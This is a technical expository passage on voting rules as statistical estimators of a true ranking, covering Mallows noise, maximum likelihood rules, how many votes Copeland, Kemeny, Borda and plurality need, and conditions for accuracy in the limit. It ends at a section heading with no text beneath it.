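Passing the test is weak evidence for a rule if the noise model is implausible. In the noise model for plurality, when the true ranking is abc, a voter puts a first with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6, then orders the other two items by tossing a coin. The voter knows something about which item is best but nothing about the order of the other two. Every noise model for plurality has this flaw. Suppose there are any number of abc votes and a single cab vote. Plurality returns acb, because c has one first place and b has none. If each abc vote made abc even slightly more likely than acb, enough of them would outweigh the cab vote. If the single vote is bac instead, plurality returns abc, so by the same argument an abc vote can't make acb more likely than abc. An abc vote therefore can't help to decide between abc and acb.

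The noise model for veto reverses the one for plurality, so a voter puts c last 55% of the time, b 27% and a 18%, and then tosses a coin to order the top two. These models could describe people who look only for the best or the worst item and fill in the rest of the ballot arbitrarily, but they don't fit people trying to order four pictures of dots.

The noise in the table for Borda is better but still odd. Voters swap the top two items 25% of the time and the bottom two 19% of the time, only because the ratio of 3 to 2 is smaller than the ratio of 2 to 1. Conitzer and colleagues use a construction that in effect replaces 3, 2 and 1 with 4, 2 and 1. The weights for abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba become 16, 8, 8, 2, 2 and 1, out of 37, so both swaps are equally likely. Pivato derives the same kind of noise by making a vote less likely the larger the sum of the squared differences between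 each item's true rank and its rank in the vote. This resembles the normal distribution commonly used for measurement errors.

The Mallows model with φ = 0.5 gives the same six votes the weights 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, out of 21. In both models, a vote that swaps one pair of neighbours is half as likely as the true ranking, but Borda's noise penalises larger errors more because it assumes that voters compare items more accurately when they are far apart. In the Mallows model, each pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. If a pair that is k places apart in the true order multiplies it by φ^k instead, the result is the squared-rank noise, and the most likely ranking is Borda's. Suppose voters judge neighbours correctly with odds of 3 to 2 (60%), and start again if their judgments form a cycle. Kemeny is the right estimator if the odds stay at 3 to 2 for every pair, and Borda is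 the right one if they rise to 9 to 4 (69%) for items two places apart, 27 to 8 (77%) for items three places apart, and so on.

Many cases lie between these two. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, let p rise with distance in any way. The most likely ranking then gives more weight to judgments between items that it places far apart, and it can contradict the majority relation even when that relation has no cycle. A small, plausible change to the Mallows model is enough to cause this in the eleven-vote profile, where the majority relation, and so Kemeny's order, is abc. If voters judge neighbours correctly 60% of the time, abc remains the most likely order only while their accuracy on items two places apart is below about 63%. Above that, Borda's order, bac, is more likely.

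Young defends Kemeny with an argument that doesn't depend on noise. Deleting the items at the top or bottom of Kemeny's output and rerunning the rule never changes the order of the rest, which is a weak form of Arrow's independence condition. In Young's example, 100 voters rank three serious items and three weak ones. Borda orders the serious items c, a, b when the weak ones are present and b, a, c when they are absent, while Kemeny returns a, b, c both times. Pivato notes that Kemeny is the only maximum likelihood rule with this property that also treats all voters equally and all items equally and respects unanimity. But the property is a reason to prefer Kemeny for estimating a true order only if the Mallows assumption is roughly right. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon show that the most likely ranking loses the property once p rises with distance.

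### Why no such noise fits Copeland

Copeland fails Conitzer and Sandholm's test. Their proof uses a fact about likelihood. Suppose a maximum likelihood estimator returns the same single order for two separate groups of voters. That order makes each group's votes more probable than any other order does. Since the votes are independent, the probability of all of them is the product of the two groups' probabilities, so the same order must be the most likely for the combined group.

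Copeland breaks this requirement in the following example with five items. All margins are 2 votes unless stated otherwise, and any pair not mentioned is tied.

- In group 1, a beats b, c and d but loses to e by 4. Item b beats d and e, c beats e, and d beats e.
- In group 2, a beats b, c and e but loses to d by 4. Item b beats d and e, and c beats d.

| Copeland score | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
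| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Each group alone gives the ranking abcde. When the groups are combined, b and c tie for first, above a, so no way of breaking the ties gives abcde. Real ballots can produce these margins. To add 2 to x's margin over y, add one ballot that ranks x, then y, then the other items, and a second that ranks the other items in reverse order, then x, then y. The two ballots cancel out on every other pair. This method needs 18 voters for group 1 and 16 for group 2.

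Copeland ignores the size of a win. Within group 1, a's 4-vote loss to e counts the same as a 2-vote loss. When the groups merge, that loss outweighs a's 2-vote win over e in group 2, so a loses to e overall. The same happens with d.

Conitzer and Sandholm consider rules that pass their test more natural when the purpose of voting is to pool information. Three other majority-based rules also fail the test. The elimination method that decided the Oakland school board election passes when it is used to produce a ranking but fails when it is used to pick a winner. In their example, a wins in each of two groups of 13 voters. When the groups are combined, a has 8 first places while b and c have 9 each, so a is eliminated first.

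The result is a limited objection to Copeland. For any given noise of this kind, some other rule is the maximum likelihood estimator, but the result doesn't establish how much less accurate Copeland is. Under the Mallows model, that estimator is Kemeny, which returns the same ranking as Copeland whenever the majority relation is a strict ranking. With three voters, three items and φ = 0.5, a cycle occurs 3.1% of the time. In those cases, if both rules break ties at random, Kemeny finds the true order 22% of the time and Copeland 17%, so Copeland's overall chance of exact recovery is less than 0.2 percentage points lower. The difference may be larger with many items and few voters, where cycles are more common. Plurality is a maximum likelihood estimator only under noise that few people would find plausible.

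The test also depends on votes being independent. Conitzer and Sandholm show that if votes may depend on one another in any way, every rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, because the noise can give probability zero to every profile on which the rule would return the wrong order. Pivato describes a less artificial model from 1963, in which Bühlmann and Huber assumed that the majority verdicts on different pairs are independent. In this model, the chance that the majority prefers a to b depends only on the gap in quality between them. Copeland is the best rule in the model for a wide variety of goals, but Pivato considers the model implausible.

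### When one voter should decide

A dictator rule can't be the best estimator if all voters are equally reliable and there are more than two of them, but reliability often varies. Suppose voter i follows the Mallows model with a personal noise level φ_i, or equivalently judges each pair correctly with probability p_i before any redrawing. The logarithm of the profile's probability is then a constant minus the sum of

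w_i × (distance from voter i's ranking to the true order), where w_i = ln(1/φ_i) = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

The most likely order minimises this weighted total distance, so the rule that picks it is a weighted version of Kemeny. Young and Pivato give the same weights.

In Young's example, five members of a central bank vote on whether to raise interest rates. Two have been right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. Each of the two better members should have about 5.4 times the weight of a weaker one. Ignoring the weaker members would waste information, because they are right more often than not. If the two better members disagree, their votes cancel and the other three decide.

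One voter should decide alone when that voter's weight, w, is at least W, the sum of all the other weights. Start with this voter's ranking as the answer and change it to another order r at distance d. The change adds w × d to the total weighted distance to the votes through this voter's own vote. By the triangle inequality, r can be at most d closer to any other vote, so the change reduces the rest of the total by at most W × d. When w is at least W, no change can lower the total, so this voter's ranking is a most likely order however the others vote. When w is less than W, the others can overrule this voter by all submitting the same different ranking.

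A voter with p = 0.9 has weight ln 9 = 2.20, and a voter with p = 0.65 has weight 0.62. Three of the weaker voters have a combined weight of 1.86, so the stronger voter decides alone. Four have a combined weight of 2.48 and can outvote the stronger one if they agree. Two equally reliable voters have equal weights, so each voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

This result supports dictatorship only if the person choosing the dictator has good evidence about who the best voter is and how much better that voter is than the rest. If the supposed 90% voter is right only 80% of the time, the correct weight is 1.39, and three voters with p = 0.65 can outvote that voter.

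### The item most likely to be best

Young found in 1988 that the Borda winner is the item most likely to be best when p is close to 1/2. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* contains a full proof for the Mallows model.

When φ = 1 − ε and ε is very small, φ^D is approximately 1 − εD, where D is an order's distance to the profile. The chance that a is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that put a first. Each item comes first in the same number of orders, so the most likely best item is the one whose orders have the lowest average D.

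This average has two parts. For a pair that doesn't include a, half of the orders with a first put one item ahead and half put the other ahead, so on average they contradict half of the voters' judgments on such pairs. This part is the same whichever item comes first. For pairs that include a, every order with a first contradicts each judgment that puts another item above a. The voters make n(m − 1) judgments about a, and a's Borda score counts those in its favour, so the number contradicted is n(m − 1) minus the Borda score. The item with the highest Borda score therefore has the lowest average distance and the highest chance of being best.

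In the eleven-vote profile, the two orders that rank b first have distances 13 and 14, an average of 13.5, and the two that rank a first have distances 12 and 19, an average of 15.5. The gap of 2 between these averages equals the difference between the Borda scores of a and b. When noise is heavy, the probabilities of the orders differ little, so b's lower average distance matters more than the single closest order, which ranks a first.

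The proof guarantees this only for φ extremely close to 1. With eleven votes on three items, its bound requires φ to be within about one ten-billionth of 1, but b overtakes a when φ is about 0.64. The limit in the theorem is therefore a poor guide to where Borda starts to have the advantage.

The same paper gives a sequence of rules that links Borda to Kemeny. Suppose the goal under heavy noise is to name the top k items in the correct order. The best list is the one with the highest sum of Borda scores minus the number of judgments that contradict the order within the list. With k = 1, this selects the Borda winner, and with k = m it selects the Kemeny ranking. For the eleven votes, the best single choice is b, but the best list of two is a and then b, which scores 12 + 14 − 5 = 21. Listing b and then a scores 12 + 14 − 6 = 20.

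### Choosing by the cost of mistakes

The best answer from the same votes can thus depend on the goal. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia generalize this in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*. In their framework, one lists the possible decisions, states how bad each would be under each possible truth (the loss), and chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss given the votes. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which all truths were equally likely beforehand and every wrong answer has the same loss, however wrong it is.

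If the loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order, the best answer depends on the probability of each pair's order across all possible rankings. In the eleven-vote profile with φ = 0.9, abc is the most likely ranking at 25%. But b is above a in bac, bca and cba, which have a combined probability of 52%, so abc is more likely wrong than right about that pair. The other two pairs are most likely ordered b above c (68%) and a above c (59%). Combining the three gives bac, which has the fewest expected mistakes. The same reasoning explains how Borda could misorder fewer pairs than Kemeny in the noisier of Mao and colleagues' simulations.

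If the only loss comes from picking the wrong best item, the best choice can differ from the item that a majority of voters rank first. Azari Soufiani and colleagues construct profiles where this happens. In one profile of this type, ten voters rank four items: five submit cbde, one submits cbed and four submit bedc. Six of the ten put c first, but with φ = 0.8, b is the best item with probability 51% and c with probability 43%. All ten voters rank b first or second, while four put c last. As the number of votes drawn from the Mallows model grows, the conflict disappears, because the item most likely to be best is almost certain to be Kemeny's top item.

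Pivato's argument for adding up scores needs no exact noise model. Suppose each item has a hidden value and each voter gives every item a score, say from 0 to m − 1, with some error. Choosing the item with the highest total gives the highest expected value as long as a higher total implies a higher expected value. This condition can hold even when the errors are large and biased. The rule is Borda, except that voters may give two items the same score. The argument supports picking one valuable item, not recovering a whole order, and it requires voters to err independently.

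Pivato doubts that voters' errors are independent, because voters read the same sources and talk to one another. Pivato also criticises starting from a familiar rule and contriving noise to justify it, and would instead start with the errors voters make and derive the estimator from those, even if nobody uses the resulting rule.

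## How many votes each rule needs

A rule that is not the best estimator can still find the true order if enough people vote. Collecting votes takes time or money, so it matters how many a rule needs. Caragiannis and colleagues fix an error probability ε and look for the smallest number of votes with which a rule returns the whole true order with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever order is true. Under the Mallows model, this number varies greatly between rules. With 40 items and φ = 0.5, Copeland needs fewer than 200 votes to succeed 95% of the time, while plurality would need more votes than there are people on Earth to succeed even 75% of the time.

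### Kemeny needs the fewest

No rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny, but this doesn't follow just from Kemeny being the maximum likelihood estimator. The measure here is a rule's chance of success under the least favourable true order, and a rule with the best average chance could still do badly under a few orders. Caragiannis and colleagues construct a noise model in which a maximum likelihood estimator needs more votes than another rule.

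Symmetry prevents this under the Mallows model. If Kemeny breaks ties at random, renaming the items changes neither the noise nor the rule, so Kemeny's chance of success is the same for every true order and its worst case equals its average. No other rule has a higher average, and a rule's worst case can't be better than its average, so no rule has a better worst case than Kemeny.

A second vote does not improve even the best rule's chance of success, because with two equally reliable voters, either voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking. The third vote is the first to help. With three items and φ = 0.5, it raises Kemeny's chance of success from 38% to about 50%.

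### Rules that follow the majority

Copeland, Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs and Schulze's method are all majority-consistent, meaning they return the majority relation whenever it is a strict ranking. They differ only in how they handle cycles and ties. If the majority is right about every pair, all five rules return the true order. A single proof therefore covers them all, by bounding the chance that the majority is wrong about at least one pair.

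The proof starts with one voter and one pair of items, a and b, where a is truly above b. It matches each ranking that has a above b with the ranking that swaps only those two items. The swap increases the distance from the true order by at least 1, so the second ranking is at most φ times as probable as the first. Summing over all the matched rankings shows that a voter is at most φ times as likely to get the pair wrong as to get it right, so the chance of getting it right is at least 1/(1 + φ). For items next to each other in the true order, the chance is exactly 1/(1 + φ), because swapping them always changes the distance by exactly 1. With three items and φ = 0.5, for example, the rankings that order such a pair correctly have weights 8, 4 and 2, and their partners have weights 4, 2 and 1.

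The next step is to add up the voters. Count +1 for each voter who orders the pair correctly and −1 for each who doesn't. The expected value of one voter's count is at least

δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ),

and the majority fails to get the pair right only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−nδ²/2) for n voters. (Caragiannis and colleagues print a stronger exponent, −2nδ², which the inequality doesn't give for quantities that range from −1 to +1. The difference affects the constant but not the order of growth.)

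Finally, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that the majority fails on at least one of them is no more than the sum of the chances for each. This sum is at most ε if

n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln( m(m − 1) / 2ε ).

For fixed φ, the number of votes therefore grows at most in proportion to ln(m/ε). With 20 items, φ = 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, δ is 1/3 and the formula gives 149 votes. Multiplying the number of items by ten adds about 83 votes, and cutting the error probability by a factor of ten adds about 41.

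These numbers of votes are guaranteed to be enough, but fewer would do. Nearly all the risk of error comes from the 19 pairs of neighbours, because voters rarely misorder items that are far apart. Using exact binomial probabilities for the neighbours and a cruder bound for the other pairs reduces the requirement from 149 votes to 67. The requirement depends much more on noise than on the number of items. For 20 items, the formula gives 38 votes at φ = 0.2 and about 5,950 at φ = 0.9.

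Computing the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general but easy with this many votes. The majority relation is then very likely to be a strict ranking, and sorting the items by their number of pairwise wins finds it.

### Why no rule can do much better

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that, for every rule, the number of votes needed grows at least as fast as ln(m/ε). For any true order, there are m − 1 orders that differ from it by one swap of neighbours. Each swapped order is at distance 1 from the true one, so their distances to any vote differ by at most 1. The same n votes are therefore at least φⁿ times as probable under the true order as under a swapped one.

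Suppose a rule succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε under every true order. If a swapped order were the truth, the rule would return it with at least that probability. Under the original order, then, the rule must return the swapped one by mistake with probability at least φⁿ(1 − ε). The rule can return only one order at a time, so these m − 1 probabilities add up, and the total can't exceed ε. This gives

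n ≥ ln( (m − 1)(1 − ε) / ε ) / ln(1/φ).

With 20 items, φ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, every rule needs at least 9 votes. This is well below 67, but both limits grow at the same rate as m rises and ε falls. Copeland therefore needs as few votes as Kemeny, up to a constant factor, even though it isn't a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model with independent votes.

The two limits differ more in how they depend on noise. As φ approaches 1, the lower limit grows like 1/(1 − φ) and the upper limit like 1/(1 − φ)². At φ = 0.9 with 20 items, they are 56 and about 5,950 votes, a range too wide to give a good estimate of how many votes are needed when voters are barely better than chance.

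These formulas also require a value for φ. Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model*, prove that φ can be estimated from one ranking of items whose true order is already known, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. An organiser could therefore estimate φ by asking voters to rank a long list with a known order before deciding how many votes to collect, provided that the two tasks are equally hard.

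### Plurality and the bottom of the order

Plurality uses only first places, so its success depends on how often each item comes first. The swapping argument gives the exact probabilities. Match each ranking that puts the item in true place i first with the ranking that swaps it with the item in true place i + 1. The second ranking is exactly φ times as probable. Each item is therefore φ times as likely to come first as the one above it in the true order, and

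Pr[item in true place i comes first] = φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

With 20 items and φ = 0.5, the best item comes first on half the ballots and the second-best on a quarter. The tenth comes first on about one ballot in a thousand, the nineteenth on one in 524,000 and the last on one in a million. Plurality provides no information about the order of the last two items until one of them receives a first-place vote.

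To turn this into a bound, Caragiannis and colleagues compare two true orders that differ only in their last two items. If neither of these items comes first on any ballot, every list of first places is equally probable under the two orders. Plurality then can't tell them apart, and its chances of being right under each add up to at most 1. This holds for any way of breaking ties that uses only the first places. Plurality can do better only if one of the last two items does come first somewhere, and the chance of that is at most n times the sum of their first-place probabilities. For a 75% chance of success under both orders, plurality needs at least

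1 / (8φ^(m−2))

votes, which is 32,768 for 20 items and φ = 0.5.

Even that number is too low, because a few first-place votes don't reliably determine the order of the last two items. Voters rank the last item first half as often as the nineteenth, and a normal approximation suggests that plurality needs roughly ten million votes to get the whole ranking right 95% of the time.

| Items (φ = 0.5) | Any rule, 95% success: at least | Copeland or Kemeny, 95% success: enough | Plurality, 75% success: at least |
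|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 123 | 32 |
| 20 | 9 | 149 | 32,768 |
| 40 | 10 | 174 | 34 billion |

More accurate voters reduce the number of votes Copeland needs, but they can increase the number plurality needs. If φ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the bound for plurality with 20 items rises from 32,768 to about 480 billion, because voters agree on the best item so often that the others rarely come first. If voters made no mistakes, Copeland would recover the whole order from a single vote, while plurality would identify only the top item, however many votes were cast. At φ = 0.9 the bound falls below one vote, so the argument doesn't rule out that plurality works reasonably well under heavy noise.

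Plurality fails only when the goal is to recover the whole ranking. At φ = 0.5, it needs only about 30 votes to put the best of 20 items on top 95% of the time, because that item receives twice as many first places as its nearest rival. Caragiannis and colleagues cite earlier work by Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg, who studied noisy signals about a single correct option and found that plurality was not far from the best possible rule.

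### Veto and other approval ballots

Veto has the same problem at the other end of the order. If we reverse the true order and every vote, the distances between them stay the same, so the reversed votes also follow the Mallows model. Last places become first places, which turns veto into plurality. Veto therefore needs as many votes as plurality, but the items it can't separate are the best ones. With 20 items and φ = 0.5, the best item comes last on about one ballot in a million.

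With few votes, veto can order the bottom two items and plurality can order the top two. A rule that counted both first and last places would still need many votes to order the middle items, because they rarely come first or last. The tenth of 20 items comes first on about one ballot in 1,000 and last on about one in 2,000.

Plurality and veto are the two extremes of k-approval, in which every voter approves their top k items and the rule sorts the items by approvals. Plurality has k = 1 and veto has k = m − 1. One might hope that some k in between works well. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, prove that none does. A ballot helps to order two items only if it approves one and not the other. If k is at most half of m, the ballots almost never approve either of the two worst items, and if k is larger, they almost always approve both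 of the two best. Whatever the value of k, a 75% chance of success requires at least

¼ × (1/φ)^(m/2 − 1)

votes. For 40 items and φ = 0.5, this is 131,072. The cause is the ballot and not the way of counting, because sorting by approvals is already the maximum likelihood estimator for such ballots under the Mallows model.

The remedy is to ask different voters for different numbers of approvals. Caragiannis and Micha prove that if the number of items each voter approves is drawn at random from 1 to m − 1, the number of votes needed grows only as a power of m. In their simulations, it grew more slowly than this bound.

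This works because the probability that a voter approves an item is proportional to the item's Borda score from that voter. A voter approves the item in position j of their ranking whenever the random number is at least j, which has probability (m − j)/(m − 1). That is the item's Borda score divided by m − 1. A full ranking provides the Borda scores directly, without the extra randomness.

### Borda's two bounds

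The Borda count gives different points to every position, so each vote separates every pair of items. But a single vote can change the gap between two items by a lot. Suppose a is just above b in the true order. By the same swapping argument, a's expected lead over b is at least δ points per vote, but a voter who puts b first and a last reduces a's lead by m − 1 points.

If the only thing we know about a vote is that it can move the gap by up to m − 1 points either way, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that b ends up level with a or ahead to exp(−nδ²/(2(m − 1)²)). Only the m − 1 pairs of neighbours matter, because if every item has more points than the next, the whole order is right. The Borda count therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

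n ≥ (2(m − 1)²/δ²) × ln( (m − 1)/ε ).

For 20 items, φ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this gives about 38,600 votes.

Caragiannis and colleagues published a bound of this kind in 2013 for every scoring rule that gives different points to every position. It grows with m² ln(m/ε), and it also rises as the steps between positions become less equal. Borda has the lowest bound of these rules because its steps are equal. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Its largest step is m(m − 1)/2 times its smallest, so its bound grows with about the sixth power of m. The bound doesn't apply to plurality and veto, which give some positions the same points.

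For about a decade, this was the standard guarantee for Borda. *Rank aggregation for non-stationary data streams* (Irurozki, Perez and colleagues, 2019), for instance, cites a polynomial number of votes as Borda's requirement. The guarantee left open whether Borda really is worse than Copeland when there are many items, or whether the proof overstated how many votes Borda needs.

Borda needs fewer votes than the earlier proof suggested. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024), in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, prove that for any fixed φ below 1, the number of votes Borda needs grows only in proportion to ln(m/ε). They wanted to combine rankings held by separate organisations that can't share them, such as medical data in different places. Borda suits this because each organisation can add up its own scores and share only the totals.

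They get this improvement because items rarely land far from their true places. They show that an item in true place i lands in place j with probability at most φ^|i−j|. At φ = 0.5, the chance that an item lands exactly ten places too high is less than one in a thousand, whether there are 20 items or 20,000. A vote can move the gap between two neighbours by m − 1 points, but this is so unlikely that it hardly affects the total. The typical size of the errors depends on φ and not on m, so the factor of m² disappears. The logarithm remains because there are still m − 1 pairs of neighbours to get right.

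Every rule needs at least on the order of ln(m/ε) votes, so the number Borda needs grows at the same rate as for Copeland and Kemeny. However, the constants in the proof are very large. At φ = 0.5, it guarantees success with about 1.3 million × ln(2m/ε) votes, or 8.8 million for 20 items and ε = 0.05. The older argument guarantees success with 38,600 votes in that case, and it gives the better guarantee up to about 280 items.

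| Rule (20 items, φ = 0.5, 95% success) | Votes that are certainly enough | Growth with m |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Kemeny | 149 (67 with a finer calculation) | ln m |
| Borda, older argument | 38,600 | m² ln m |
| Borda, Sima and colleagues | 8.8 million | ln m |

The figures for Borda are upper limits from proofs that use very loose estimates at several steps, so Borda may need far fewer votes. They don't show that Borda needs hundreds of times as many votes as Copeland. Plurality's 32,768 is a lower limit, so the bounds can separate Borda from plurality when there are many items, but they can't show how far apart Borda and Copeland are for a given number of votes.

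### One voter, however many vote

Extra voters don't help a dictator rule, whose chance of exact recovery is always 1/Z, where Z is the sum from the Mallows formula.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give Z as a product:

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

This is because any vote can be built by adding the items one at a time in their true order. Each new item starts at the bottom and can move up past any number of the items already there, and each item it passes puts one more pair in the wrong order. The second item can pass 0 or 1 items, which gives the factor 1 + φ. The third can pass 0, 1 or 2, which gives 1 + φ + φ^2, and so on. Each combination of moves produces a different ranking, so the product of the factors equals the sum of φ^d over all rankings.

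At φ = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 38% for three items to 20% for four, 0.3% for ten and about one in 300,000 for 20. Beyond the first few items, each extra item roughly halves the chance, because it multiplies Z by a factor close to 2.

To succeed 95% of the time with 20 items, a dictator would need a φ of about 0.0027, which means ordering neighbours correctly 99.7% of the time. Copeland reaches the same success rate with 67 voters who each order neighbours correctly only two times out of three.

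### Incomplete votes

Few people will rank even 20 items. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) studies votes in which each person ranks only a subset of the items, with Mallows noise within the subset. The number of votes needed depends on how often each pair of items appears together. If every pair appears on at least a share s of the ballots, this number grows in proportion to ln(m/ε)/s, and no rule can improve on this rate for every set of ballots with the same s.

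The method is close to Copeland. For each item, it counts how many others beat or tie it among the voters who ranked both, then sorts the items by this count. The proof is the same as for complete votes, except that each pair now has about n × s comparisons instead of n. With 20 items, φ = 0.5 and 95% success, the guarantee still requires up to 149 comparisons per pair, regardless of ballot length. If each voter ranks five items and all pairs appear equally often, s is 1/19 and about 2,800 voters are enough. If each voter compares only two items, s is 1/190 and about 28,000 are enough.

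In simulations with 20 items and φ of about 0.14, Fotakis and colleagues found that the number of votes this method needed for 95% success did grow in proportion to 1/s. They also proved that when there are too few votes for exact recovery, the method still puts each item within a certain number of places of its true position, and that this number shrinks as votes are added.

In this model, a voter who sees only two items puts them in the wrong order with probability φ/(1 + φ), or one in three at φ = 0.5, even if they are the best and worst of the whole list. On a complete ballot, the same voter would almost never put the worst item above the best. If real voters find items far apart in the true ranking easier to compare, even without seeing the items in between, short ballots should be more informative than the model implies.

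Borda doesn't directly apply when voters rank subsets of different sizes. Third place out of three means something different from third place out of ten, so average positions aren't comparable.

A ballot can also be incomplete because voters look at all the items but list only their top k, so the missing items are the ones they rank lowest rather than a random selection. Collas and Irurozki (2021), in *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings*, analyse Borda on such lists and conclude that it needs more votes to order two neighbours the lower they stand in the true order. They describe this increase as polynomial, but it must be much steeper when the lists are short. By the result that Caragiannis and Micha use for approval ballots, a top-k list includes either of the last two items with probability at most 2φ^(m−1−k). With 20 items, lists of five and φ = 0.5, that is at most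 one ballot in 8,192, so any rule would need thousands of ballots to get any evidence of which item is last. If each voter instead ranked a different random five of the 20 items, one voter in 19 would compare the last two.

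## What happens when the noise is of another kind

The vote counts above assume Mallows noise. Real errors can look quite different, as they did when workers ordered pictures of dots for Mao and colleagues, and nobody knows in advance what form they will take. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal, accuracy in the limit, which a rule can meet under many kinds of noise at once. A rule is accurate in the limit if its chance of recovering the true order exactly goes to 1 as the number of votes grows, whichever order is true. Statisticians call this consistency.

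This requirement is easy to meet under the Mallows model. Copeland, Kemeny, Borda, plurality and veto all meet it, even though plurality needs millions of votes to order 20 items. A dictator rule doesn't, because its chance of success stays the same however many votes are cast.

If votes are independent draws from one noise model, the share of voters who submit each ranking approaches that ranking's probability as the number of voters grows, so a rule's long-run result depends only on those probabilities. Copeland returns the true order if voters are right more often than wrong about every pair. Borda returns it if items higher in the true order earn more points on average, and plurality returns it if those items are ranked first more often. Some noise models meet one of these conditions but not another.

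Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a general version of the condition for majorities. They assume that a group judges several connected yes-or-no questions and that its members are independent, equally reliable and right more often than wrong on every question. As the group grows, the majority verdict on each question becomes almost certain to be right. The chance that the verdicts contradict one another therefore goes to 0, because the true answers are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List call their assumptions "very unrealistic", although they show that voters need only be competent on average.

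### Noise that falls with distance

Caragiannis and colleagues relax the Mallows model. They still require rankings nearer the true order to be more probable than those farther away, and rankings at the same distance to be equally probable, but they let the probability fall with distance in any way.

If the true order is abc, the probabilities of each vote could be 18% for abc, 17% each for acb and bac, 16.5% each for bca and cab, and 15% for cba. Voters would put neighbours in the true order the right way round only 51.5% of the time. Copeland would still find the true order 95% of the time with roughly 4,000 votes.

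There are other ways to measure the distance between two rankings. The footrule distance adds up how many places each item has moved, and the maximum displacement is the furthest any item has moved. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps that turns one ranking into the other, where a swap can exchange any two items, not only neighbours. The Hamming distance counts the places where the two rankings have different items.

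| Distance from abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Footrule | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum displacement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cayley | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hamming | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The choice of distance determines which mistakes are equally likely. Under the Cayley distance, a voter is as likely to reverse the whole order as to swap the top two items.

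### Two families of rules

Copeland and Kemeny are majority-consistent, which means they return the majority relation whenever it is a strict ranking. Borda, plurality and veto belong to a second family, the position-consistent rules. If ranking the items by how often they appear in the top k places gives the same strict order for every k from 1 to m − 1, a position-consistent rule must return that order.

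In the eleven-vote profile, b has 5 first places, a has 4 and c has 2. In the top two places, b appears 9 times, a 8 times and c 5 times. Both counts give the order bac, so every position-consistent rule returns bac.

All positional scoring rules are position-consistent because their scores come from these counts. An item's score is its number of appearances in the top k, multiplied by the drop in points between place k and place k + 1, summed over every k. (The points for last place add the same constant to every item.) Each drop is 1 for Borda, so b scores 5 + 9 = 14 and a scores 4 + 8 = 12, as before. Plurality has only one drop, after first place, as does veto, before last place. If an item leads another at every k, it has a higher score under all of these rules, because no drop is negative and at least one is positive.

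The majority relation of the same eleven votes is abc. A rule in both families would have to return both abc and bac, so no rule can belong to both. Caragiannis and colleagues use this profile for their proof.

### Which distances are safe

Caragiannis and colleagues call a distance measure majority-concentric if, for any two items a and b with a truly above b, at least half of the rankings within any given distance of the true order put a above b. They prove that a distance measure has this property if and only if every majority-consistent rule is accurate in the limit under all noise models in which a ranking's probability falls with its distance from the true order.

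For a pair in which the true ranking puts a above b, the proof lists all rankings that put a above b, from nearest to farthest from the truth, and does the same for those that put b above a. It then matches the two lists position by position. If the distance is majority-concentric, each ranking in the second list is at least as far from the truth as its partner, so it is no more probable. The true ranking heads the first list and is strictly more probable than its partner. Adding up the probabilities shows that voters are more likely to put a above b than the reverse. With enough votes, the majority is therefore right about every pair.

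Conversely, suppose the true ranking puts a above b, but most rankings in some neighbourhood of it put b above a. A noise model can give nearly all the probability to that neighbourhood and spread it almost evenly, with slightly more on rankings nearer the true one. Each voter is then more likely than not to put b above a, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

For position-consistent rules, the corresponding property is that, for every k, every neighbourhood contains at least as many rankings with a in the top k as with b in the top k, and at least one neighbourhood contains strictly more. Distances with this property are called position-concentric, and they are exactly the distances that make every position-consistent rule accurate in the limit. The proof uses the same matching, this time between rankings with a in the top k and rankings with b in the top k.

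The Kendall tau, footrule and maximum displacement distances have both properties. Under all three, if a ranking correctly places a above b, exchanging the two never brings it closer to the truth. For majorities, this exchange gives the required matching. For positions, a ranking with both items in the top k is matched with itself, and the exchange matches the others. Copeland, Kemeny, Borda, plurality and veto therefore all recover the true order in the long run if the probability of a ranking falls as its distance from the truth grows, under any of these three distances.

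The Cayley and Hamming distances fail the test for positions. With three items and the true order abc, both distances make acb, bac and cba equally likely, and bca and cab equally likely. Items b and c come first equally often, so plurality can't order them however many people vote. Veto can't separate a and b, because they come last equally often. Borda still works in this example, because b comes second more often than c. Copeland also works, because voters are right more often than wrong about each pair. The theorem gives the condition for every rule in a family to work, so some rules can still work when others in the family fail.

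### When more votes make things worse

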